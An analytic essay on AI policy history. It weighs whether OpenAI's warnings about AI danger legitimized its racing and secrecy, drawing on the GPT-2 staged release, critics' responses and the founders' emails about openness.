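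Alexander's *Against SURA* (2026) gives the argument its fullest recent form, although he applies it to careful companies in general and had objected to OpenAI's plan when it launched. He prefers what he calls Plan A, a global pause lasting decades if possible. Plan C is for a world where nobody can arrange such a pause. Under Plan C, the companies that take alignment (the problem of making AI pursue what people intend) seriously build up a lead over those that do not. Just before superintelligence, they pause together for as long as the lead lasts, perhaps two months or six, and use their very advanced models to help with alignment research. They release the result at the last moment before the careless companies catch up.

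Alexander says that until about 2023, most of the AI safety community thought a global pause was unlikely and expected to need Plan C. If he remembers correctly, OpenAI's founders did not have to invent an excuse for racing, because people with no shares in the company found much the same reasoning persuasive.

Some simple arithmetic shows how much the argument requires. Suppose that AGI is certain to arrive if OpenAI joins the race, and has a probability q of arriving if OpenAI stays out. Let r be the risk of catastrophe if OpenAI wins, and w its chance of winning. Let R be the risk if a rival builds AGI without OpenAI in the race, and R′ the risk if a rival wins against OpenAI. Joining reduces the total risk only if

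w·r + (1 − w)·R′ < q·R

A developer can be twice as safe as its rival and still increase the risk of catastrophe by competing with it. With made-up figures of 10% for r and 20% for both R and R′, if OpenAI is sure to win, joining reduces the risk as long as q is above 50%. If OpenAI has only an even chance of winning, q must be above 75%. If the competition also makes the rival hurry, raising R′ to 30%, joining at those even odds does not reduce the risk even if AGI was certain to arrive anyway.

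#### Whether AGI was coming anyway

O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, objects that once people accept AGI as inevitable, they stop asking whether anyone should build it. The companies have recently weakened the claim of inevitability. Senior figures at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other laboratories signed a statement, which Clark reproduces, asking the American government to support an international effort to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) quotes the view that racing ahead whatever the consequences "seems absurd" to anyone who takes the stakes seriously.

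A company can ask for an agreement and race until one exists without contradicting itself, just as a country can propose disarmament and keep its weapons in the meantime. But once a company asks for an agreement, its argument for racing holds only as long as governments and rivals refuse to cooperate. The request also raises the question of how hard the leading companies tried to get cooperation before they had so much to lose from it.

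#### Whether a lead would give real influence

Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, compares Plan C with the cruder view that America must dominate AI because Americans are the good guys. He admits that they sound very different but thinks they lead to "basically the exact same thing". Anybody can claim to be the good side and accelerate, so an outsider cannot identify the careful developer by its willingness to make the argument. Some developers may still be less dangerous than others.

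In a reply quoted by Pace (2026) in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Alexander argued by comparison that war is evil, but it would be wrong to demand that Ukraine surrender unilaterally. Likewise, nobody should have nuclear weapons, but no country should give up all of its own while its enemies keep theirs. Pace offers different comparisons. In one, drug cartels are preparing to overthrow the Mexican government, and a militia prepares to overthrow it first, promising to arrest the cartels and restore democracy afterwards. Pace asks whether a government that had stopped the cartels should then reward the militia.

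The two accounts differ on what happens if the better side wins. Ukraine can win a war without destroying itself, but Pace's militia is a threat to the government however good its intentions. A careful company is also a threat if it does not know how to control what it builds. Alexander's comparisons work best for someone who thinks a few extra months of alignment research could make a large difference. For someone who thinks the problem would take decades, a six-month lead would help very little.

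The choice may also be less stark than either set of comparisons implies. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a laboratory that stops training its most capable models, moves the staff to alignment and products, and resumes training if no other laboratory stops. The laboratory would learn whether its rivals were willing to slow down, and it would not permanently give them the lead. Irving thinks arrangements that depend on what others do are difficult in practice, because they require companies to act on ambiguous evidence about their rivals, which companies seldom do.

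#### Whether the leader would stay careful

Alexander's defence of the AI leaders' sincerity contains some of the best evidence against trusting the leader to be careful. In 2017 Amodei hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, as OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser. Hedley suggested to executives that OpenAI might avoid a "catastrophic" arms race by forming a coalition of laboratories that would eventually work with an international body resembling NATO. Hedley later told The New Yorker that Brockman kept returning to how OpenAI could raise more money and win. This is one participant's memory, and Brockman may remember the argument differently. But it suggests that people inside OpenAI proposed an alternative to racing, and that at least one founder judged the proposal by whether it would help OpenAI win.

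A more recent accusation concerns how OpenAI trains its models. Lovely (2026), in *The AI Race Was Already Out of Control*, discusses a report in The Information that OpenAI had made its Astra model more capable with a technique that also made it harder to understand. Lovely says the leading companies had until then largely avoided such dangerous training methods, though no law stopped them from using them. That restraint is a reason to trust them, but it also makes the reported breach more serious, because if the report is right, OpenAI was near the front of the field and gave up a precaution its competitors had been observing.

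### The safety advocates' case against OpenAI

People who thought AI might kill everyone were among OpenAI's first critics. In *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), published a few days after the launch, Alexander objected to OpenAI's promise to share its work. He imagined a world in which anyone could build an atomic bomb as cheaply as a Model T Ford. Its leaders, delighted that no country could monopolize the weapon, send instructions to every household, and within a week everyone is dead. His complaint was the opposite of the later one about secrecy. Safety advocates were asking OpenAI to publish less before it had a product to protect, so the company did not simply invent the safety argument for secrecy once it had trade secrets.

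Ben Hoffman made a broader case in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, published in 2017 on LessWrong, the forum where much of the Rationalist discussion of AI takes place. He argued that if OpenAI was making progress towards superintelligence, sharing it widely could be extremely harmful. If it was not, which he thought more likely, OpenAI was presenting ordinary AI research as a route to safe superintelligence and drawing attention and money away from people working on the real problem. He noted that Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks, had just made its largest grant ever to OpenAI.

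Hoffman took the danger seriously, and his second possibility is a claim about legitimation. In it, he also identifies an audience and a payment, which most versions of the marketing argument don't. His guess that OpenAI's work had little to do with superintelligence looks much less plausible now than it did then, but that makes his first possibility more important.

Yudkowsky blamed the founding of OpenAI. In 2021 he wrote that a spirit of cooperation had begun to form among AI researchers, and that Musk destroyed it by starting OpenAI and making the question who would own the technology. More people came to a similar view because of ChatGPT's release. On a forum post by Akash, one commenter wrote that ChatGPT had brought in billions from people who would otherwise have ignored AI, and concluded that "the AI Safety community has created the AGI race".

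Yudkowsky can accept that a race was possible before 2015 and still hold that OpenAI sped it up and made cooperation harder to arrange. Two objections to his view are fair but don't refute it. The first is that DeepMind was already working on AGI. The second, made by some LessWrong writers, is that OpenAI and DeepMind, whose founders at least worried about safety, were better leaders than a hedge fund or Facebook would have been.

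The safety advocates' conduct complicates their case. *What just happened?*, an essay on the movement's mistakes, says that its members rarely criticized AGI companies until recently, and mentions only a handful of exceptions before ChatGPT. It adds that many of them accepted arguments about how to make AGI go well and almost never objected when others misused those arguments. If that is right, OpenAI benefited from the silence of the people best placed to criticize its safety argument.

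The AI researcher Nate Soares co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky. In *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* (Soares 2026), he says that if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI with anything like current methods, everyone on Earth will most likely die. He then asks why companies that are so worried do not stop. The news site Zeteo published the essay as one half of a debate, and Marx took the sceptical side the next day. Both writers are hostile to the companies, so Soares's belief in the danger should not be read as support for OpenAI.

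Some opponents of the race grant that Alexander has a point. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, agrees that a global pause probably will not happen and that the world should prepare for that. But he puts the burden of proof on the builders, who need "a damn good reason" to continue with something that might kill everyone. He also doubts that calls to stop much harm the fallback plan, since some actions could help both.

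### Where the three accounts differ

| | The critics: the warnings legitimized OpenAI's conduct | The defenders: honest caution and a reasonable strategy | The safety advocates: sincere fear and a harmful response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the fear sincere? | Often, according to Hao; some others suspect a con | Yes | Yes, at least for many |
| Was the danger real? | Many say no; Hao's argument does not depend on it | Yes | Yes, and racing increased it |
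| Did the rhetoric help the company? | Yes, by winning consent, money or attention | Perhaps a little, but it also brought hostility and calls for regulation | Yes, especially with donors and recruits who feared AI |
| Was scaling justified? | No | Yes, because it worked and a careful developer had to keep up | No, because it left less time to solve alignment |

The founders' private emails can provide evidence on whether they used warnings of catastrophe as a deliberate sales tactic. But signs of fear in the emails would not settle the dispute between the defenders and the safety advocates, because both expect to find them. That dispute depends on whether fear led the founders to look for ways to cooperate with Google or ways to beat it, and whether rivals then sped up because of OpenAI.

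Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI, has defended the decision to withhold GPT-2 as sensible caution under uncertainty. If he is right, the record should show that staff worried about misuse before the press took an interest, and that they released larger versions as evidence about the harm came in. If the decision was a publicity stunt, OpenAI would have needed attention but very little research.

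The defenders' account of scaling also holds only if experimental results made larger models look promising before anyone used the danger to argue for them. The critics need to find cases in which those results were not enough to win support.

OpenAI's behaviour when caution meant giving up revenue, speed or a competitive advantage bears most directly on the defenders' case, since they have to show that the company stayed careful while leading the field. They would expect it to have accepted such losses at least some of the time, along with rules that constrained it. The safety advocates would expect sincere people to have kept finding reasons not to stop yet.

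## Whether withholding GPT-2 was a publicity stunt

According to Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys*, OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 in February 2019 was the first known case of a major research organization citing safety as its reason for keeping AI work secret. Many AI researchers called the decision a media stunt.

### What OpenAI announced

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on text from 8 million web pages, and the model could continue almost any opening a person typed. In the best-known example, someone entered two sentences about scientists finding a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. GPT-2 named the animals Ovid's Unicorn and invented a biologist, Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz, to investigate them. OpenAI said that a good sample usually took a few tries. Even on subjects heavily covered in the training data, such as Brexit, the model produced reasonable text only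 about half the time, and it sometimes described fires burning under water.

GPT-2's writing could startle specialists too. In KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), a former OpenAI intern recalled searching a dialogue model's output in late 2016 for a single sentence that sounded plausible in context, and being shocked by GPT-2's unicorn story.

On 14 February OpenAI published a technical paper, some code and the smallest of four versions of GPT-2, which had 124 million parameters, about a twelfth as many as the largest. It withheld the larger versions, the training data and the training code. OpenAI called this an experiment and wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It expected other researchers to reproduce the work and hoped to give the field time to discuss the consequences first. It promised to discuss its strategy again in six months but did not promise to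 release the full model.

Some journalists knew about GPT-2 in advance because OpenAI had emailed them under an embargo, an agreement not to publish before a set time, according to The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator*. The World Economic Forum (2019) recounted that Wired tried the model with the prompt "Hillary Clinton and George Soros" and got political conspiracy theories. David Luan, OpenAI's vice president of engineering, told Wired that a malicious person might be able to "generate high quality fake news". Wired ran a headline calling GPT-2 too dangerous to make public, and The Guardian ran one telling readers to brace for the robot apocalypse.

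Matt Gardner, a language researcher, complained that no researcher he knew of had seen the large model, though journalists had. OpenAI had consulted some outsiders on drafts of its announcement, and it thanked the law professors Ryan Calo and Rebecca Crootof and the language researcher Sam Bowman, among others, for their comments. But reading a draft is much less useful than testing the model, which OpenAI had let reporters do.

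### The danger was disinformation

OpenAI withheld GPT-2 because it feared misuse, mainly the mass production of deceptive text, rather than human extinction. The episode therefore supports the claim that OpenAI used safety to justify secrecy, but it is weaker evidence that warnings of catastrophe provided that justification.

The fear of misuse and the fear of extinction also have partly separate histories. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis on how AI researchers share their work, traces the phrase "malicious use of AI" to a 2016 post by the AI researcher Ian Goodfellow. Goodfellow called it "dangerously limited" to worry only that a superintelligent machine might pursue the wrong goals, because people with bad intentions would have AI as well. In 2018 a large group from Oxford, Cambridge, OpenAI and elsewhere developed the idea in a report, *The Malicious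 Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Its lead author, Brundage, later helped decide how OpenAI would release GPT-2. Since Goodfellow, one of the early proponents of the concern about misuse, raised it to correct a narrow focus on superintelligence, it is hard to treat it as a disguise for fear of extinction.

There are still connections between the two kinds of danger. OpenAI justified the decision with the sentence in its Charter about "safety and security concerns", which covers both, and described GPT-2 as possibly the "early beginnings" of concerns that would grow. Readers of the news coverage may not have noticed any distinction. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, quoted the robot apocalypse headline and asked for education about AI instead of "existential fear-mongering about vague threats". OpenAI had briefed the reporters, so it bears some responsibility for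 what they wrote, but it had not told them that GPT-2 might end the world.

### The charge of hype

Anima Anandkumar, a Caltech professor who also directed machine learning research at Nvidia, was among the angriest critics. In a tweet reproduced by Packt Hub, she told Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, that OpenAI was hyping its work, spreading fear and making the results harder to reproduce. She also called the decision "Malicious BS", according to The Lowdown Blog's *AI researchers debate ethics of sharing* (2019). Her more substantial objection, reported in VentureBeat's *AI Weekly*, was that withholding the model would hurt students and academics with the least access to computers, while doing little to stop malicious people from copying the published method.

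François Chollet, who created the deep learning software Keras, was among those who called the decision a publicity stunt. Another researcher, Mark Riedl, wrote that OpenAI had done good work, and that withholding the model made the work look more important, prevented others from replicating it, and let OpenAI talk about saving the world. Riedl was right about the incentives, but a sincerely worried laboratory would have gained the same benefits.

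Zachary Lipton, a machine learning professor, made a more careful case on his blog, *Approximately Correct*. He thought both sides might be partly right. OpenAI's staff often spoke about AI falling into the wrong hands, and he found it plausible that the fake articles had alarmed them. But he also thought OpenAI had a history of promoting immature work by emphasizing human safety. His example was New York Times coverage of OpenAI's finding that a program given the wrong objective learns the wrong behaviour, which he considered unsurprising. The big stories about GPT-2 appeared at the same time as OpenAI's own post, which made a planned media campaign likely.

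Lipton had taken the danger seriously since 2015, when he trained a network to write product reviews in the style of particular reviewers. But he objected that GPT-2 was ordinary science, an advance that any of dozens of laboratories might make within a month or two, so withholding one model would achieve nothing. When a reader pointed out that OpenAI expected others to catch up and wanted time to prepare, he answered that a PR stunt was the wrong way to start a serious discussion.

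EFF made a related criticism of the evidence, saying that OpenAI had published a bulleted list of risks without a rigorous assessment, and that outsiders could not do their own without the model. EFF also rejected OpenAI's phrase "responsible disclosure", which comes from computer security. In that field, a researcher who finds a flaw in a program keeps it private until the manufacturer has fixed it, and then publishes. No manufacturer could fix people's willingness to believe fake news, and OpenAI had set no date for publication.

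OpenAI's representatives later said they had not meant journalists to think that GPT-2 was known to be dangerous. They said they had been unsure that it was safe and were worried about text generators in general. The Next Web replied that OpenAI had invited the confusion by sending an email that was half about GPT-2 and half about the ethics of releasing such models. It concluded that OpenAI had manipulated the press, "whether intentional or not".

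### The case for holding back

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the deep learning group fast.ai, had helped develop the methods behind models like GPT-2 and had warned about their misuse. Howard (2019), *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, argued that researchers underrated the model because they judged it by its technical novelty, which was slight, while every layperson he had spoken to was stunned by what it could do. He thought the public began to take the danger seriously only after OpenAI demonstrated it.

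Howard was less sure that OpenAI should keep the model private, and he tried to estimate what effect secrecy would have. The previous GPT model had taken eight graphics processors a month to train, and GPT-2 was about ten times the size, so he assumed that someone in a hurry would need 80 processors for a month. At Amazon's prices for spare capacity at the time, that would cost around $50,000, or perhaps twice as much with trial and error. Secrecy would therefore delay a copy by at least a couple of months. It would also shut out small organizations, but not a foreign government willing to spend $100,000 on swinging an election, the threat that worried him most.

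Howard valued the delay, because releasing a dangerous tool without warning leaves nobody time to prepare. But he also thought more people could build defences if they had the model. He wrote "Frankly, I don't know" about whether OpenAI should release it.

Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, was more certain. His article in The Gradient, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, answered an open letter urging OpenAI to release it. His main worry was astroturfing, the faking of grassroots support. A company or government can already pay people to post comments, but that is slow and expensive, and readers can spot the repetition in comments generated from a template. GPT-2 could write any number of short, varied comments on any subject. They would not need to be very coherent, since incoherent fake news had already succeeded.

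Zelikman also answered the claim that GPT-2 was no real advance. The LAMBADA test measures how well a program predicts a word from a long passage of context. Results are given as perplexity, which is roughly the number of words the program is choosing between. GPT-2 scored 8.6, compared with the previous record of 99 and about 1 or 2 for people. Zelikman accepted that most of the improvement came from more data and computing power, but thought it was useful to learn that those alone could achieve so much.

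In a section of his essay headed "Legislation Needs Hype", he argued that refusing to publish at all would put more pressure on lawmakers than announcing a delay of a few months. He also thought it was better to debate publication now, when the model had limited consequences, than to wait for a more dangerous one. So one of OpenAI's best defenders thought the publicity was useful. Someone who wants laws against a danger has an honest reason to seek attention for it, so OpenAI's seeking attention is poor evidence that its fear was fake.

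### Nine months of releases

OpenAI announced its policy of staged release in May. By November it had published all four versions. (It originally described the two smallest as having 117 million and 345 million parameters.)

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI said about the decision |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Withheld larger versions for fear of deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale |
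| May | 355 million | Many others could already train a model this capable; larger versions went to selected partners |
| August | 774 million | Cited early research by partners and discussions with other laboratories |
| November | 1.5 billion | Found the largest version only slightly more convincing, and saw no strong evidence of misuse |

#### Other people's copies

Staged release could work only if other laboratories did not publish their own copies first. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Some of them were cautious too. The company Hugging Face withheld the large model, and researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington withheld the large versions of GROVER, a similar program that writes fake news so that researchers can learn to detect it. No one had publicly released a model of GPT-2's full size.

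In June, a student named Connor Leahy announced that he had trained a copy of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and would publish it on 1 July. He had spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800 on it, using processors that Google lent to researchers for free. He explained his reasons at length and asked people to persuade him he was wrong. Clark and two of GPT-2's creators talked with him for an hour without changing his mind. He decided not to publish the model after talking with Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of superintelligence.

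Leahy still agreed with most of his original case, but he now thought researchers needed to respect one another's safety concerns before somebody built something truly dangerous. Fear of far more powerful machines did lead him to keep a text generator private, but he gave up little, because his copy was weaker than the smallest version OpenAI had already published.

Other laboratories showed restraint at first, but by November they had published larger language models than GPT-2. By then, withholding the largest version could do little to keep the technology from people who meant harm. OpenAI finished its schedule anyway, explaining that it wanted to give the field an example of a complete staged release.

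#### What the follow-up research found

OpenAI published *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* in August 2019 and revised it that November. Partners at four universities and institutes studied the model. In one early survey, Cornell researchers asked people whether news articles were credible. In one group, 72% found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from The New York Times. A person had chosen some of GPT-2's better samples, as a disinformation campaign would, so the result reflects human selection as well as the model's output.

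For the November release, the Cornell team compared the credibility of text from different sizes of GPT-2. The average scores, out of 10, were 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* cites the small final gain as a reason for publishing the full model. Doubling the size from 774 million parameters added only 0.19 points, compared with 0.65 for the previous increase in size.

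This was a reasonable way to judge the last release, but it does less to justify the whole series. If a developer checks only whether each version is much more dangerous than the one before, it can reach a dangerous model in small steps without finding a reason to stop. OpenAI's August decision is also hard to reconcile with the idea that evidence of harm determined the timing of releases. OpenAI wrote that the results on persuasion made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models" in the same post in which it released a larger one. The spread of copies probably affected the timing at least as much as evidence of harm did. According to MIT Technology Review, some researchers thought the copies had already made the secrecy pointless.

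The results on detection were discouraging. OpenAI trained a program to distinguish GPT-2's writing from human writing on the web, and it identified text from the full model about 95% of the time. OpenAI had estimated in August that a detector in real use would need to be right 99.9% to 99.99% of the time. To see why, suppose that one article in a hundred is machine-written and a detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds. Out of 10,000 articles, it will catch 95 of the 100 fakes but also flag 495 of the 9,900 genuine ones, so about five out of six flagged articles will be genuine. At 99.9%, about nine in ten flagged articles would be machine-written.

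A team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies tested deliberate misuse by training GPT-2 further on extremist writing. The resulting models could generate propaganda for white supremacy, jihadist Islamism, Marxism and anarchism, so the danger OpenAI had described was technically possible. OpenAI found people discussing how GPT-2 might help with spam and phishing, but no code or instructions for doing so and no instances of real-world misuse. It acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

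That absence of evidence has more than one explanation. GPT-2 may have been too unreliable to be useful to propagandists, as OpenAI suggested when it predicted more misuse once such models became more coherent. The delay might have discouraged some people from misusing it, or misuse may have gone unnoticed, which is a real possibility when detectors are this poor. The research therefore cannot show that withholding the model prevented harm, but it suggests that any harm from the smaller versions was modest.

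### Practice for AGI

In early 2025 OpenAI gave a new account of the episode in a post on its approach to safety. Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* that OpenAI said it had once expected AGI to arrive in a sudden leap. On that assumption, a laboratory can only practise for that leap by treating existing systems with far more caution than their abilities seem to require. "This is the approach we took for GPT‑2," OpenAI wrote. It now preferred to release systems and learn from how people used them.

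Brundage, who had left the company, objected that OpenAI was rewriting history. He said that "none of" the GPT-2 decision had depended on thinking that AGI would arrive suddenly. In his view, OpenAI had released the model incrementally and shared what it learned at each stage, the same approach the company now said it believed in. He suspected that the new account was meant to make caution look foolish and to require overwhelming evidence of imminent danger from anyone who wanted a delay.

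The disagreement matters to the critics' claim because, if OpenAI's 2025 account is right, fear of AGI helped cause the company's first major act of secrecy, even though OpenAI mentioned only fake news and spam when it announced the decision. If Brundage is right, fear of misuse was enough to explain it. Both had a reason to favor their own account, since OpenAI was defending a looser policy and Brundage was defending a decision he had helped make.

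OpenAI's 2019 documents do not mention a sudden leap, which supports Brundage on the point he disputed. But they also support a milder version of what OpenAI said later. In February it wrote that AI researchers would "eventually need to tackle the issue of publication norms", and in November it hoped its example would help "developers of future powerful models". Its staff were worried about GPT-2, but they were also practising for more dangerous systems. They could have wanted that practice whether they expected AGI to arrive suddenly or gradually.

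Brundage's account also needs qualifying, because OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages but announced the stages only in May, after three months of criticism. Shevlane notes that in February the policy looked like a permanent partial release, though OpenAI hinted that it might reconsider. But Amanda Askell and Brundage said that month that OpenAI was considering sharing the model with vetted researchers, so it had at least part of the later policy in mind.

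Looking back on the decision in 2024, Clark, who had by then moved to Anthropic, thought that he and his colleagues had been right about the direction of AI but wrong about the timing. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, quotes him comparing AI forecasts to the finance saying that a market can stay irrational longer than an investor can stay solvent. An investor can be right about where prices are heading and still go bankrupt by acting too soon.

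This is a fair verdict on the forecast, but it can excuse almost any false alarm, because a warning with no date can always come true later. Because OpenAI acted early, academics went without the full model for nine months, and OpenAI lost credibility that it might need for a warning about a more capable system. The benefit was temporary because training a copy kept getting cheaper. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, calculated in January 2026 that the cost of training GPT-2 had fallen 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5 times a year, as Willison records. At that rate, a copy costing $100,000 in 2019 would have cost $16,000 two years later.

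### Which evidence separates caution from publicity

Much of the evidence people cite about GPT-2 is consistent with either a publicity stunt or sincere caution. The headlines brought OpenAI attention whether or not publicity was its aim. Its eventual release of the full model could mean that the danger was never serious, or that careful people had checked and found less danger than they feared.

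The critics' strongest evidence is how OpenAI dealt with the press. A laboratory that wanted to know whether a model was dangerous would be expected to give it first to specialists in language and disinformation. OpenAI let journalists try GPT-2 before most specialists could, and it published no detailed assessment for specialists to check. Its policy team may have believed, as Zelikman did, that only public attention would start a debate, but OpenAI still put spreading the warning ahead of having it tested.

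The evidence that OpenAI's concern was sincere comes from before and after the headlines. Brundage had published his report on malicious use a year earlier, before OpenAI had GPT-2 to promote. Nick Cammarata, an OpenAI researcher, said that there had been a lot of internal argument about the release and that he was sad to think of the applications hobbyists could not build. Once the story had faded, OpenAI spent months on detectors, partnerships and surveys, then reported that it had found no strong evidence of misuse. A company that wanted only to make its product sound dangerous would have had no reason to publish that finding. OpenAI might have done some of the research to repair its reputation among academics, but a company staging a publicity stunt would have tried to avoid damaging that reputation in the first place.

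The best explanation is that OpenAI's staff were worried about GPT-2 and also wanted the world to notice their worry, which is enough to reject the charge that they invented the danger for publicity. This does not refute Hao's argument, because a sincere warning can still make secrecy respectable. Some people outside the company came to approve of the staged release. Peter Eckersley, research director of the Partnership on AI, an industry body to which OpenAI belonged, called it "a useful experiment". Commentators at Lawfare praised OpenAI for starting a public debate and for sharing the model with trusted partners, though they wanted future developers to consider a wider range of risks. But the researchers whose consent OpenAI most needed for a new rule about publication largely objected, so in 2019 the safety argument only partly legitimized withholding the model, at best.

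### The comparison with Mythos

The episode became a standard joke about AI companies that say their models are too dangerous to publish. The joke was circulating again in April 2026, the month Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model. On 8 April, surprisetalk, a user of the technology forum Hacker News, posted Slate's 2019 article about GPT-2. One commenter wanted a compilation of "classic OpenAI moments", including the alarm over an early image generator that made 64-by-64-pixel pictures. The commenter loved OpenAI's coding tool but was tired of years of exaggeration.

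The joke relies on hindsight about GPT-2 and leaves out how uncertain OpenAI said it was in 2019. It also uses one company's record as evidence about another's model, although Clark's move from OpenAI to Anthropic does partly connect the two decisions. OpenAI's poor timing in 2019 is a good reason to ask Anthropic for demonstrations that outsiders can check, but it isn't evidence of what they would find.

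## Why OpenAI stopped sharing its research

When OpenAI launched in 2015, its founders promised to strongly encourage its researchers to publish. By March 2023 the company would not disclose even the size of its best model. The founders had always expected to keep some work private, because they thought it might be dangerous. Later they also had commercial reasons for secrecy, which they were not always open about.

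### The "second key"

In June 2015, six months before OpenAI's launch, Altman told Musk by email that the people governing the lab would have "an ongoing conversation about what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't". In October he proposed a Safety Board that would start with himself and Musk and perhaps add three more members within a year. According to Field's list of the trial exhibits, *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*, he called the board the "second key" for releasing anything that could be dangerous. Researchers would not be able to release a hazardous system on their own authority.

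By 20 November Altman had drafted the idea as a bylaw. Any technology that might compromise "the safety of humanity" would need the board's consent before release, and researchers' employment contracts would refer to the rule. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes Musk's reply, in which he objected to the laboratory's ties to Y Combinator, the startup investor that Altman then ran, and to the proposed corporate structure, but not to the limit on releases.

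The plan is good evidence that the founders' caution was sincere, since they had no research to protect yet and were writing only to each other. But it was much narrower than OpenAI's later secrecy. A rule about technology that threatens humanity would not stop a company from publishing a model's size or describing its training data. The plan also left the founders in control, since Altman, Musk and Sutskever were to be the first directors and planned to elect only two outsiders to join them.

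Eighteen days later, Musk and Altman were drafting the launch announcement, and both wrote of spreading AI "as broadly as possible". Musk told Altman that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent". OpenAI needed to offer recruits something besides money, because its first offers were for $175,000 a year, while Facebook had verbally offered one of the founding researchers about $1.25 million. In their drafts, Musk and Altman admitted that the pay was low and hoped that the goal and structure would matter more to the best people. The published announcement added the word "safely" to the promise but did not mention a board that could block releases.

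### The email of 2 January 2016

The founders praised openness in interviews after the launch. Three weeks later, on 2 January 2016, Demis Hassabis, who ran the competitor DeepMind, objected in a private email to Musk. Hassabis wrote that open-sourcing AI was no "panacea" for the safety problem and might increase the risk to the world. He linked to Alexander's *Should AI Be Open?*, the essay that compared making AI open to sending every household instructions for an atomic bomb. Early public copies of the email hid Hassabis's name, but Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces it from the trial record with his name restored.

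Hassabis had reasons both to favor and to oppose OpenAI's openness. DeepMind could use whatever OpenAI published, so he was arguing against a free supply of research. But the promise of openness was helping OpenAI hire, and on the day of the launch Altman had heard that DeepMind was preparing "massive counteroffers" for OpenAI's entire staff.

Musk forwarded the message to his co-founders, and Sutskever answered within the hour. He wrote that Alexander was concerned with a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it so quickly that nobody has time to correct a mistake or catch up. If a safe AI is also harder to build than an unsafe one, a developer who skips the safety work would finish sooner. Publishing everything would then let an unscrupulous developer with an "overwhelming amount of hardware" start building at once, without having to discover the methods,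 making it more likely that the first AI to take off is unsafe.

The argument is weaker if any of its conditions fails. If AI improves slowly, other developers have time to respond. If safe systems are no harder to build than unsafe ones, publication helps careful developers as much as careless ones. If someone lacks the hardware, they can do little with the published methods.

Sutskever concluded that OpenAI should "start being less open" as it got closer to building AI. He took the company's name to mean that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and thought it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was still "definitely the right strategy" in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup" to Sutskever's message.

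Both OpenAI's defenders and its critics can cite this email. Sutskever was answering a safety argument in private, more than four years before OpenAI had anything to sell, so he was not inventing an excuse to protect a product. But he also valued openness as a way to attract staff and expected to abandon it, which researchers who joined OpenAI to do open science would have wanted to know.

The two readings are compatible, but the email gives less support to the idea that warnings of catastrophe won people over. In early 2016 Sutskever thought openness was attracting recruits, and the danger was his reason for eventually giving it up.

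Musk's 2024 lawsuit called OpenAI a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft, according to Fortune (2024). OpenAI responded by quoting Sutskever's email and Musk's reply, "Yup", to show that Musk had accepted the plan. The quotation in OpenAI's post stops just before the remark about recruitment, although the company published the email itself with the post.

The founders partly disclosed the exception to Wired. In March 2016 a Wired fact checker asked whether OpenAI was giving away all of its research. Brockman drafted an answer, which Musk approved, saying that giving research away was the best approach in the short term, but that later it might be better "not to immediately share a potentially dangerous technology". He did not mention recruitment. In reply to another question, he gave the main argument for openness, that many AI agents of similar ability "could keep any one bad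 actor in check". That could work if AI improved gradually, but in a hard takeoff one system would outpace the others. Brockman told Wired that he would not claim to have all the answers.

### Doing Google's research for free

Open research also helps competitors. In July 2017, when Sutskever told Musk about OpenAI's recent achievements, he included DeepMind's use of an OpenAI algorithm in its work on simulated parkour. The next day Musk sent him and Brockman an article about China's plans for AI, warned that China would "do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop", and suggested that this might be another reason to change course. Brockman agreed completely. Fear of theft by a foreign government involves both security and competition, and the men did not separate the two in their emails.

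Karpathy made the competitive argument most clearly, on 31 January 2018. He had left OpenAI for Tesla the previous year, and Musk had asked him what to do about Google's lead. Karpathy thought that AI progress came mainly from computers, data and infrastructure, and that the core algorithms had hardly changed since the 1990s. In his view, any company could copy a published improvement almost immediately, but OpenAI could not raise enough money to use its own ideas on Google's scale. If OpenAI kept publishing, he argued, it "might in fact be making things worse" by helping Google "for free".

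Karpathy's reasoning resembles Sutskever's from two years earlier. Both men thought that published methods most benefit whoever has the most hardware. Sutskever worried that this would be someone unscrupulous, while Karpathy worried about Google. To some of the founders, these were nearly the same fear. Musk had written in 2016 that it would be "really bad news" if DeepMind won, and anyone who believes that would see keeping research from a rival as a safety measure.

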